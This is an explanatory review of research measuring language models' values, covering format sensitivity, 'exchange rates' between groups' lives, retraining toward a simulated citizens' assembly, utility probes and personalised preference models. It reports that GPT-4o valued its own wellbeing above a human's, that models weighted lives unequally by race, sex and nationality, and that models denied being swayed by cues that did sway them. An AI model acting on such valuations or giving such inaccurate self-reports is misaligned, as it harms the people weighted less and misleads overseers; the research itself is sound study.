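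Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more alike as models become more capable. They compared each model with the four others whose scores on the MMLU exam were closest. The higher the scores, the less utilities varied within these groups (a correlation of −0.976). The correlation is so strong partly because neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the trend. Some convergence would appear even if models' values never changed, because weak models choose less consistently and their fitted utilities contain more noise. The researchers suggest that models converge mainly because they learn from much of the same text.

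Models can converge across a broad list of outcomes and still have lasting differences on particular values. If the list includes both an asteroid strike and the gift of a kayak, models will agree on a lot of it even if they disagree about freedom and love. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, using a measure of how much more one model favours a word than the other does. Relative to Gemma, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap generally grew with size. The measure gives more weight to words that a model is likely to say, so part of the growth may come from larger models being more certain of their answers. But there is no sign that the two families are becoming more alike on this point.

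### Do the leans survive a change of question?

The main objection to this research is that its results may come from the format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions with data from 15 countries. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. A researcher could therefore place the same model near different countries by changing the format.

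They also found that results on a few topics don't reliably predict results on others. When they grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six barely better than random groups would, in both the human data and the models' answers. This is consistent with the finding that text-davinci-003 was liberal in general but conservative on religion.

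Khan and colleagues tested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives in different countries unequally. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

This shows that a forced choice can turn a weak tendency into a ranking, and the same could be true of the 150 policies. The forced choices may still be meaningful, because a person with a slight preference might also pick "no preference" if offered it, and GPT-4o may have learned that neutrality is the expected answer to such questions. Khan and colleagues conclude that narrow tests of this kind can't support broad claims, but not that such tests are invalid.

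Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *GYROval*. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable options. Half of the scenarios set obedience against personal freedom and equality, which they call "emancipative" values, and the other half set sacred values against secular ones. The models chose the emancipative or secular option 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. Yet the models' ranking was fairly stable across four roles. Agreement between the rankings was 0.69, where 1 means an identical order and 0.25 is expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both the emancipative and secular scales, while some models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

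Didenko and colleagues varied the role, topic, language and randomness of the answers, but used a single prompt template and a fixed order of options, so their study doesn't test the format changes that caused the most trouble for Khan and colleagues. The fixed order is a particular concern because the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look emancipative and secular. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it can rank models but can't show whose values they share.

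The findings of Christian and colleagues hold up best against the objection. They didn't use a survey scale, they varied the wording, and the pattern reversed when they asked for the worst thing instead of the best. A model that just favored certain words would have ranked them highly both times. The secular lean in *EVALUESTEER* also partly holds up, because the models chose between full written replies rather than points on a scale, although the test covers only 24 conversations. Santurkar and colleagues' main results held when they repeated their analysis with other templates and reordered answers. Claims about exactly which country or group a model resembles most are much less secure, because changing the format can shift a model's answers by more than the distance between the groups.

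### Telling a model whose views to use

Naming the user's group in the prompt does little to correct a model's default lean towards one group, though it is the simplest remedy. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They gave the group as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Even with the best of these three formats for each question, most models matched the groups' opinions only modestly better. The improvement was similar for most groups, so the gaps between groups remained.

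Elle tried the same three methods on reward models and found that most matched the target group better without the prompt. Those models had learned to score replies, and nothing suggests they had learned to adjust for a described user, so this weakness may be specific to older reward models.

Models also have difficulty representing the opinions of different countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every cultural dimension, and markedly different from the real national figures. A direction fitted to such answers could capture little difference between countries. Khan and colleagues used an automatic method to find a better prompt for each country, but the models' answers were still almost twice as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another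 (a ratio of 1.94, compared with 6.14 for an ordinary prompt). Real answers from a different country would therefore have been a better guide to a country's opinions than the answers these models gave when told to represent it.

More specific information about a user helps more. Ghate and colleagues combined 18 sets of values, from real World Values Survey answers, with 16 sets of style preferences into user profiles. Each full profile contained about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style. With the full profile, the best model picked the reply that suited the user about 75% of the time, up from 42% with no profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%.

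The 99% figure is partly built into the test, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly using the relevant statements. The gap still shows that models struggle to identify which of 200 facts about a person matter for a given question. Accuracy was one or two percentage points higher for users with secular values, so a little of the lean remained after the models read the profile.

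Models also gave too much weight to style. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the six models chose the reply with the matching style more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. If Joseph were religious and liked short answers, they would usually choose a short secular reply for him over a long religious one.

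The results differ mainly because the prompts contain different information. Given only "widowed man over 65", the model has to infer Joseph's views, and the early models matched the views of such people worst. Including a statement that he would like company at mealtimes removes most of the guesswork, but it requires asking him first.

### Retraining towards a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, which is to retrain the model so that its utilities match those of a citizens' assembly. Real assemblies bring together a representative group of people, chosen by lottery, to discuss a question before voting. The researchers simulated one with Llama 3.3 70B:

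1. For each pair of outcomes, they drew ten profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and added a political party based on figures for the state.
2. Llama played the citizens through two turns of discussion, with one randomly chosen citizen speaking in each turn.
3. Each citizen reasoned about the discussion and voted, and the share of votes for each outcome became the training target.

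They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce those shares. If p is the share of citizens who prefer A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of choosing each outcome, the training minimises

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

The training loss is smallest when P(A), the model's probability of choosing option A, equals p, the share of citizens who prefer A. If seven of the ten citizens prefer paying for night-time carers to building care homes, the model learns to choose carers 70% of the time. On questions left out of training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7% to 79.6%. The model also moved away from the cluster of other models on the political map.

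This replaces one aggregate with another. The old utilities came from the model's training, with no deliberate decision about whose views should count, while the new ones come from a stated procedure meant to represent the whole country. That is an improvement for policies everyone has to share. But the target records only the share of votes, not who cast them, so the retrained model has no more information about Joseph than the old one did. The accuracy test counts agreement with the minority as an error, much as pooling people's choices tends to favour the majority's choice.

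The simulation also falls well short of a real assembly. At most two of the ten citizens speak before the vote. Ten votes is a small sample, so even if the country were evenly split, one side would get seven or more votes about a third of the time. Since Llama plays every citizen, any mistake it makes about older or religious people becomes part of the target. The 79.6% figure therefore measures how well one Llama model copies another's simulation of the American public.

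### From answers to directions

If a model's answers lean toward one group's opinions, its utility direction may not lean to the same degree. A probe whose predictions correlate at 0.9 with a model's utilities still leaves 19% of their variance unexplained. If much of that variance comes from outcomes on which groups disagree, the direction could understate the model's lean. It could also exaggerate the lean if it tracks words associated with one side of a dispute.

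Didenko and colleagues provide some of the little evidence on probed directions. They trained linear probes on four open models to predict which of the two options each model would choose, using 60 scenarios for each scale. Because some models nearly always choose the same side, the researchers compared each probe with a rule that always guesses the model's more common choice:

| | Emancipative scale: probe | Always guessing the common choice | Secular scale: probe | Always guessing the common choice |
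|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 51.7% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| A-vibe | 78.3% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 51.7% |
| T-lite | 95.0% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

All eight probes beat the simple rule, by 6.7 to 40 percentage points. Gemma's probe has the highest accuracy in the table, 96.7%, but the smallest margin, with 58 correct answers out of 60 compared with the rule's 54. Reporting only the best layer for each probe inflates the margins somewhat.

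The order of the options makes the probes hard to interpret. Since the emancipative or secular option usually came second, a probe that only detected that the model was about to choose the second option would also do well. Writing the directions into the models' activations reversed between 50% and 100% of their choices, but a direction that represented "choose the second option" could do the same. In three of the four models, the effect was at full strength at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Didenko and colleagues set aside 40 control scenarios but didn't run the probes on them, so their results don't show how specific the directions are to values.

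Even if these probes do detect values, they predict the model's own choices, and there are no survey answers to compare those predictions with. They show that we may be able to read which side the model takes in a dispute from its activations, but not that the direction favours one group of people. The results of Gilg and colleagues come a little closer to showing such a preference, because their direction in Gemma clearly separated the two parties' positions under a Democrat prompt but barely did so under a Republican one.

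Reward models offer indirect evidence about utility directions. Most calculate their score as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, which is a linear readout, and the studies above show that such scores can match some groups' opinions better than others'. But training a reward model usually changes the whole network as well as the readout weights. Training a utility probe leaves the network unchanged, so the probe's direction could behave differently.

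A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could use a utility direction to score the 150 policies and ask a representative sample of Americans to rank the same policies. They could then check whether the direction's ranking is closer to that of younger or older people, or of Democrats or Republicans, and whether it leans toward one group more or less than the model's own choices do.

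## Do models weigh different people's lives and wellbeing equally?

When tests force models to choose whom to save, most models favour some groups over others. Some of these preferences appear in models from different developers, but their size changes a lot with the question. We therefore shouldn't treat the published ratios as the weights a model would use in a real decision.

Giving people's interests more weight is different from sharing their opinions. A model could agree with Ruth about religion, politics and care homes and still send the only ambulance to Joseph. Opinion surveys can't detect how a model weighs people's interests, so researchers ask models to choose between benefiting one group and benefiting another.

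### Computing an exchange rate

Mazeika and colleagues borrowed a concept from economics, the rate at which someone would exchange one good for another. They wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be people from a particular country, and fitted utilities to a model's choices as before. For each X, they then fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here b is the utility of one unit, because ln(1) is 0, and a sets how fast utility rises with the number of units. On this curve, going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. The researchers left out any good whose utilities fit the curve poorly.

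To get the exchange rate, we set two curves equal and solve for the numbers. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is ln(10), or about 2.30, for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one person from Japan then has a utility of 2.30. Saving N people from the United States has the same utility when ln(N) = 2.30, so N is 10 and the exchange rate is ten to one. Whenever the slopes are equal, the rate is

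e^((difference in b) / a)

The exchange rate therefore depends heavily on the slope. If a were 0.5 for both countries, the same difference in b would give a rate of 100 to 1. When a model's utility changes little with the number of people, even a slight preference for one person over another can produce an enormous exchange rate.

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of people. With a slope of 1.2 for the United States, one person from Japan would match 6.8 Americans, but 100 people from Japan would match 316 Americans, or about 3.2 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one figure for each pair.

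These utilities are all fitted to one model's choices, so they share a unit, unlike utilities fitted to different people's choices. An exchange rate therefore shows how the model's choices trade one person's life against another's, but not whether the trade is fair.

### GPT-4o and later models

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o weighed about ten lives in the United States the same as one in Japan. The order of countries, from most to least valued, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers also found that roughly ten Christian lives counted the same as one atheist's life.

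Mazeika and colleagues compared named individuals by quality-adjusted life years, a measure from health economics in which one unit is a year in full health. The education activist Malala Yousafzai ranked at the top of the resulting chart and Vladimir Putin at the bottom. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. One ratio on the chart is 6.4 × 10²¹, far larger than the number of years that all the people who have ever lived could have had in total. It almost certainly comes from extending a nearly flat curve well beyond any quantity in the questions, so the order of the individuals is more believable than the distances between them.

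In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium (2025) ran the experiment on newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. Most of the questions were about saving people from terminal illness, and the models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

Most models valued white lives least. GPT-5 valued all other racial groups almost equally, with one life from any of them worth about 20 white lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one South Asian life as much as 18 white lives, and one black life as much as eight white lives. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave results similar to GPT-5's. Kimi K2, another Chinese model, valued one South Asian life as much as 799 white lives.

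The gaps between women and men were smaller, but nearly every model weighted women more heavily. One woman counted as much as about 1.5 men for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.35 for GPT-5 Mini and 12 for GPT-5 Nano. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast weighted people roughly equally across both race and sex. Arctotherium suspects xAI did this on purpose, but offers no direct evidence.

Results for immigration status varied more. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one undocumented immigrant as highly as more than 40 native-born Americans, or about 7,000 US immigration enforcement (ICE) agents. DeepSeek V3.1 valued one native-born American as highly as 4.33 skilled immigrants. Grok 4 Fast ranked the groups much as Haiku did, but valued an undocumented immigrant only 30% more than an ICE agent.

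GPT-4o's ranking of countries was unusual, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was the closest to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, its highest-ranked nationality, only 33% more than the French, its lowest. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked Americans first. GPT-5 placed almost exactly equal value on people from different countries, though Arctotherium tested it with a different question, about people dying.

A slight preference in a model's choices can correspond to a large exchange rate. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) reports that seven models chose the female option between 51.8% and 54.6% of the time in dilemmas about citizenship, work, family and education. In the Thurstonian model, a 54% choice rate corresponds to a utility gap of 0.1 when the combined spread is 1. If saving twice as many people also adds 0.1, two men match one woman, but if adding 0.1 takes ten times as many people,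 the rate is ten to one. These percentages are therefore compatible with the large ratios for sex, although the dilemmas were not about saving lives.

### What the questions might be measuring

Critics of the original study objected that its prompt presents the two options as news, calling them "observations about the state of the world". A report that firefighters rescued ten residents from a burning care home also implies that the home caught fire. Likewise, a model that values all patients equally might still rank a report about one country's patients lower because of what the report implies about that country.

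The paper's lead author replied that the team had intended the model to compare states of the world. Terminal illness occurs everywhere, so a report of it reveals little about a country. The team had also tried a version about people "who would otherwise die", to rule out differences in healthcare, and found similar utilities. This answers part of the objection. But when one critic reran the experiment on a smaller model, telling it that only one of the two outcomes would happen, the gaps between countries shrank dramatically.

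A second objection is that forcing a choice creates the preference. When Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair of countries. They conclude that the model largely constructs its answers to suit the format of the question. They averaged ratings rather than fitting curves, so they didn't recompute the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues reply to this kind of concern by arguing that averaging over both orders of the options already allows for indifference. But this averaging doesn't help if the model breaks ties by picking whichever group sounds more sympathetic.

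GPT-4o may also deny valuing one country's people above another's when someone asks directly. Mazeika and colleagues treat its forced choices as better evidence than its denial. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) provide some support for distrusting such denials in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They added cues to prompts and then asked the models about them. In 78% of the cases where a cue had pushed choices against its own recommendation, the models correctly identified the cue but said it hadn't affected them. Still, the unreliability of a model's denials doesn't show that its forced choices predict what it would do.

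The most serious problem is that the gaps between groups may depend on how the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities stayed highly correlated when they rephrased the question or placed it after long software logs. But those correlations cover a broad range of outcomes, so the gaps between groups could change a lot without lowering the correlations much.

In Arctotherium's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most of all the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second least, although the two terms describe much the same people. A weight on those people's interests wouldn't change with their label, so the model must be responding at least partly to the label's associations. Changing the benefit also changed the ratios. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued a white person's life year about half as much as anyone else's, a far smaller gap than for terminal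 illness. When asked about deaths, it valued Middle Eastern people less than white people, though many of its answers to that version were unusable.

Blandfort and colleagues asked newer models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which of two groups of one to ten people to save. The groups differed in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. Adding a short cue, such as a sentence saying that the user would rather save poor people, moved choice rates by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points from simply repeating the questions. In 44% of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue, the models were easier to push towards one group than the other. An even split without a cue therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment once a prompt contains more context.

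Letting a model reason before answering may reduce the gaps. The original study's lead author said that reasoning brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. Blandfort and colleagues found that reasoning made models less responsive to users' stated preferences and emotional appeals in these choices, but more than tripled the effect of examples in which the smaller group was saved. Reasoning can therefore also introduce bias if the model treats biased examples as a sign of what the task requires.

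### From forced choices to decisions

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed, and some of it conflicts with the exchange rates. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested several generations of models on real mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's race. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. By contrast, *AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self Improvement* describes a study by Ivan Arcuschin and others in which all the models favoured applications associated with women and minorities.

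Neither result refutes the exchange rates, because these studies tested decisions about loans rather than lives and used different models. But if models had one fixed weight for each racial group, we would expect them to favour the same group more consistently. Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly, including lives saved in particular countries. This is another reason to doubt that forced choices predict behaviour.

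Models can also treat groups unequally in realistic tasks, and added context can reverse which group they favour. In a small pilot, Blandfort and colleagues had GPT-5.2, without reasoning, decide which queue of visa applicants an office should process first. It chose applicants affiliated with a Christian parish council over those affiliated with an Islamic centre 89% of the time. When the prompt added that the office had usually prioritised the parish group, the figure fell to 11%.

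### Separating a weight from an artefact

A real difference in weight should remain when we change the description but keep the people and the stakes the same. To test this, we could describe one group in several ways and measure its members' interests in lives saved, deaths avoided and years of good health. If "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants" get very different rates, the experiment is measuring reactions to words. The prompt should also state that exactly one of the two outcomes will happen and that everything else is equal.

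An answer of "no preference" is more informative when the numbers of people differ. Suppose a model can save one person from Japan, save ten people from the United States, or say that it has no preference. It should save the ten if it counts everyone equally, and be indifferent if it values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives. Answering "no preference" would therefore be evidence against equal weights, unless the model refuses to compare lives, whereas the same answer would fit equal weights if there were one person from each country. Repeating the question with one and ten people from the same country would detect such a refusal.

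Researchers could then test whether the same weights predict decisions in which only the group changes, as in the mortgage study. They should include a trait that ought to be irrelevant, such as handedness. Blandfort and colleagues found appeals to protecting minorities in their models' reasoning about left-handed and right-handed people. If a model gives left-handers extra weight for that reason, some of its preference for other minorities may come from the same general rule rather than from a view about those particular people.

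So far, the tendency to favour women seems the most likely to reflect a real difference, because it appears in models from different developers and in two kinds of question. The figures for immigration status are the weakest evidence, because they depend heavily on the labels used.

### Right about each person, unequal between them

These exchange rates come from models' choices, not from their activations. But a probe fitted to a model's utilities will tend to reproduce whatever weights those utilities give to different people. This could happen even if the probe ranked every outcome correctly for each person, because multiplying all of one person's scores by the same positive number doesn't change that person's ranking.

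Suppose Ruth and Joseph both need a night-time carer, and only one is available. The probe scores Ruth at 1.0 with the carer and 0.2 without, and Joseph at 0.5 with the carer and 0.1 without. It correctly scores each of them as better off with the carer. If we add up the scores, the total is 1.1 when Ruth has the carer and 0.7 when Joseph does, so Ruth gets the carer.

If Ruth and Joseph need the carer equally, the probe gives Joseph's need half the weight it should. Even if he needed the carer one and a half times as much as Ruth does, the same scaling would put his gain at 0.6 and hers at 0.8, so she would still come first. Checking the probe against each person's choices separately would never reveal the error. Researchers would have to test it on cases where helping one of them means not helping the other, and decide beforehand how much each person's gain should count.

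## Do individuals' preferences need separate directions, or a few shared ones?

A few shared directions can be enough if each person has their own weights on them. This takes much less data than fitting a separate direction to each person and, unlike a single pooled axis, it can give Ruth and Joseph opposite rankings. But experiments with real people have had mixed results on how much the personal weights add, and the differences captured so far are mostly in which style of chatbot reply people prefer.

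### Shared scores and personal weights

Imagine a table with a row for each person, a column for each option, and that person's score for that option in each cell. Nobody can observe the whole table, because each person makes only a few choices. But if people's tastes overlap, the table is simpler than it looks. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, who call their method PReF, both treat it as the product of two much smaller tables:

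P = WR

P holds everyone's scores. Each row of R is a basis function, which gives each option a score that is the same for everyone. W holds each person's weights on the basis functions. Film recommendation systems have long used the same idea.

Suppose R has one row for independence and one for company, and Ruth and Joseph's town also offers sheltered flats, which are private but have shared meals:

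| | Staying at home | Moving into care | Sheltered flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Company | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Ruth weights independence at 0.9 and company at 0.1, so home scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, care scores 1.4 and the flat scores 4.0. Joseph's weights are 0.1 and 0.9, which give 1.4 for home, 4.6 for care and 4.0 for the flat. The basis scores are the same for both, but Ruth and Joseph rank home and care in opposite orders.

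The saving grows with the number of people. A table for 1,000 people and 500 options has 500,000 scores. With two basis functions, we need only 1,000 numbers for the options and 2,000 for the people.

Once researchers have learned the basis from many people, they can keep it fixed and estimate a newcomer's weights from a few choices. Say that Amina moves to the town and chooses the flat over home and the flat over care. If her weight on independence is w and her weight on company is 1 − w, the flat beats home by 3 − 4w and beats care by 4w − 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of her making both choices is

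σ(3 − 4w) × σ(4w − 1)

This is largest when w is 0.5. Two choices are therefore enough for a rough estimate of w, which more choices would improve. The estimate predicts that Amina would be indifferent between home and care, although nobody asked her to compare them.

PReF also selects which questions to ask. It picks the pair of responses for which the predicted choice varies most across the weights that still fit the person's answers. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

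The link to utility directions is close, because LoRe's basis functions are linear probes in its experiments. Bose and colleagues ran each text through an existing reward model, took 4,096 numbers from its last stage before the score, and learned several directions in that space. If those directions are a₁, a₂ and so on, a person's own direction is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Each person therefore has a separate direction, but it is a weighted mixture of the same few shared directions. The probe is subject-conditioned because its output depends on whose weights it uses.

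### What a small basis can't express

With only one basis function, LoRe gives everyone the same ranking. Its weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1, so each person's only weight is 1. PReF allows any weights, but all positive weights give the same ranking. A person with a weight of 2 just chooses more consistently than a person with a weight of 0.5. A negative weight reverses the whole ranking. That could separate Ruth from Joseph on home and care, but it would also give them opposite rankings on everything else, even on questions where they should agree, such as whether a care home should have working fire alarms.

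LoRe's restriction on weights still matters with more basis functions. Each person's score is a weighted average of the basis scores, so if every basis function scores option A at least as high as option B, nobody can prefer B. Suppose the town builds a second block of flats, without shared meals, that scores 4 for independence and 1 for company. A man who hates eating with strangers would prefer it to the first block. LoRe can represent him as indifferent, by putting all his weight on independence, where the two blocks tie, but not as preferring the second block. PReF could represent that preference by giving company a negative weight.

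LoRe can get around this by learning an additional basis function that rewards solitude. If PReF can represent a group of people with two functions, LoRe can represent them with three, because we can always draw a triangle around their weights and use its corners as the new basis. But LoRe would learn a function that rewards solitude only if the training data includes enough people who dislike company. Someone who dislikes company more than anyone in the data may still fall outside the triangle.

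The names "independence" and "company" are also a convenience, since the fitted functions come without labels. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many different bases produce exactly the same scores. For example, we could replace independence and company with their sum and their difference, adjust everyone's weights, and leave every ranking unchanged. A large weight on one function is therefore weak evidence that the person holds a particular value. For the same reason, we should count the dimensions of people's preferences from their scores rather than from the weights of separately fitted probes.

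### Results with real people

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset described in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who described themselves, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then talked to chatbots about anything they liked, something important to them, or a subject that divides their community. After their opening message, they saw replies from up to four of 21 models and rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. Its participants are disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking.

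Bose and colleagues learned a basis from 643 of these people and tested it on another 643, using about four examples from each newcomer to fit their weights. They also used a dataset in which 40 paid workers chose between summaries of Reddit posts. There they learned the basis from 20 workers and fitted weights for the other 20 from 50 choices each. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly:

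| | One pooled score | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, people in the training data | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PRISM, new people | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| Reddit, new people (100 choices per training worker) | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Reddit, new people (150 choices per training worker) | 64.3 | 66.7 |

The ten-point gain for new people on PRISM is surprisingly large, given that four examples provide so little information about anyone. The pooled score may have been a weak baseline, since it had to learn 4,096 weights from roughly 2,500 examples and could easily have fitted chance patterns in the data. On Reddit, the gap shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when both methods had more training data, as we'd expect if part of LoRe's advantage comes from learning the shared preferences better.

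If everyone had the same weights, LoRe's basis would reduce to a single linear score, like the pooled one. Testing the basis with everyone's average weights, or with a stranger's, would therefore show how much of the ten points comes from fitting the weights to each person. The baselines in *LoRe* don't include this test, but its accuracy on new people kept rising as it used more of their examples, which is some evidence that the weights capture real differences.

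Kirk and colleagues ran a more direct test. Two years after the original study, they brought back 530 PRISM participants and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM choices
- the same model trained on those choices with a personal component for each participant
- a standard Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

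The personal component works much like LoRe. Each participant has their own weights on a shared bank of components, and the weighted mixture goes in front of the prompt as ten artificial words.

Participants chose the personalised model's first reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the standard model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After a full conversation, they rated the personalised model 5.78 points out of 100 above the standard one, and the pooled model 4.33 points above it. Three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on everyone's choices together. The remaining difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant but small. Participants said they would pay about ten cents a week more for the personalised model than for the pooled one.

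These results conflict with Bose and colleagues' less than they seem to. Predicting which of several old replies someone preferred is a different task from writing a new reply that they will like. The pooled model in *PRISM-X* was also much more flexible than a single linear score. Kirk and colleagues note that people with different tastes tend to ask about different things, so a model can partly adapt to the person by responding to the question. Some of what looks personal in LoRe may therefore already be present in the prompt. *PRISM-X* is the better guide to how much personal weights would improve what people actually experience.

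Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who chose between two replies to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one reply was GPT-4o's default answer and the other was a revision selected to suit those weights. Volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

That is good evidence that people preferred the revised answers to GPT-4o's, but weaker evidence that they preferred them because the answers suited them individually. The study didn't compare answers based on a volunteer's own weights with answers based on another volunteer's, and most volunteers might have liked a more engaging revision either way. The volunteers were also graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT focused on science and technology, so their tastes may be unusually similar. Some nearly always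 preferred the personalised reply, while others were close to indifferent.

### Results with simulated people

PReF's results on PRISM come from simulated choices rather than the participants' own. PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of replies, but in PRISM each person mostly saw replies to their own messages. So Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o read the participants' profiles and choose on their behalf, with 50 simulated people for each pair. PReF's replies beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from a simulated newcomer, and 80.2% after ten. We can't compare these figures with LoRe's 71.0%, which measures how well it predicted real people's choices.

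PReF used the same simulation to estimate how many basis functions people need. With 40 answers from each simulated user, accuracy improved little beyond six functions. But GPT-4o played the users, so this estimate counts the dimensions along which its portrayals vary. If it plays every lonely widower in much the same way, the estimate will miss disagreements among real widowers. The limit of 40 answers could also keep the estimate low, because so little data can't support many weights per person, even if people differ in many ways.

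*LoRe* also includes a test on simulated users, whom Bose and colleagues created by mixing the scores of ten reward models. LoRe predicted 93.3% of the choices of the most diverse group of new users, compared with 86.4% for a pooled score. The weights in each mixture were positive and added up to 1, as LoRe assumes. The result therefore shows that LoRe can recover this structure when it exists, but not whether human preferences have it.

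Kirk and colleagues provide a good reason to keep simulated and real results separate. They had GPT-4o play each of their participants and rank the four models after reading that participant's real conversations. Each model's overall popularity was almost the same in the simulated rankings as in the real ones (a correlation of 0.99). But GPT-4o picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Simulated people can therefore reproduce a population's preferences very well and still be a poor test of whether a method has captured one person's taste.

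### A shift that everyone shares

In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also looked for personal differences directly in a model's activations. They used a benchmark of six tasks in which a model has to imitate what a particular user would write or choose, such as a headline, the title of a scientific paper or a tag for a film. For each query, they recorded an activation halfway through Llama 2 7B, then added relevant text from the user's history and recorded it again. They subtracted the first activation from the second and averaged the differences over each user's queries to get one shift per user.

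They then counted how many dimensions it takes to account for most of the variation in these shifts, out of the 4,096 numbers in an activation:

| Task | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Categorising news | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Rating products | 3 | 18 | 93 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | 3 | 32 | 177 |
| Titling scientific papers | 4 | 40 | 203 |
| Writing headlines | 34 | 167 | 368 |

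In Liu and colleagues' main table, which covers news categories, tweets and paper titles, 1 to 4 dimensions account for 80% of the variation and 20 to 203 account for 95%. They conclude that personal information lies in a small number of dimensions. They also found that all users' shifts share a large common part, and that individual shifts vary around it.

The first column is less impressive than it looks because it includes what users have in common. The researchers measured variation from zero rather than from the average user. If they had subtracted the average first, the average position along the first dimension would be zero, but it is far from zero. Suppose one user's shift is (10, 1) and another's is (10, −1). The first dimension accounts for 99% of the variation measured this way, although the two users differ only along the second. The single dimension for film tags could therefore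 mostly describe what users share. The last column is probably a better guide to how they differ, and it suggests dozens or hundreds of dimensions for most tasks.

The common shift might come from adding any personal text at all. Liu and colleagues checked whether longer prompts were responsible by adding random text of the same length, which produced a much smaller shift. But unlike a user's history, random text isn't coherent and doesn't contain worked examples of the task. Another user's headlines would have been a better control, because they are just as relevant to writing headlines.

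Several of their other results suggest that a stranger's text would produce much the same common shift. In a related experiment, they trained a shared adjustment on five different random groups of users, and its usefulness to new users hardly changed. Changing the task sometimes mattered much more. An adjustment trained on film tags worked almost as well for news categories as one trained on news categories (81.5% accuracy against 81.8%), but for paraphrasing tweets, one trained on headlines cut the overlap with the users' real wording from 0.49 to 0.21. So the common shift most likely reflects what a good answer to the task looks like, more than personal preferences.

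The personal adjustment helps much more on some tasks than on others. On headlines, word overlap with the user's real headline was 0.030 for the unadapted model, 0.189 after training on everyone's data and 0.207 after adding the personal adjustment, so the shared training accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement. On film tags, the personal adjustment raised accuracy from 46.6% to 63.0%, probably because two people can reasonably tag the same film differently, and the film's description doesn't indicate which tag a given user would choose.

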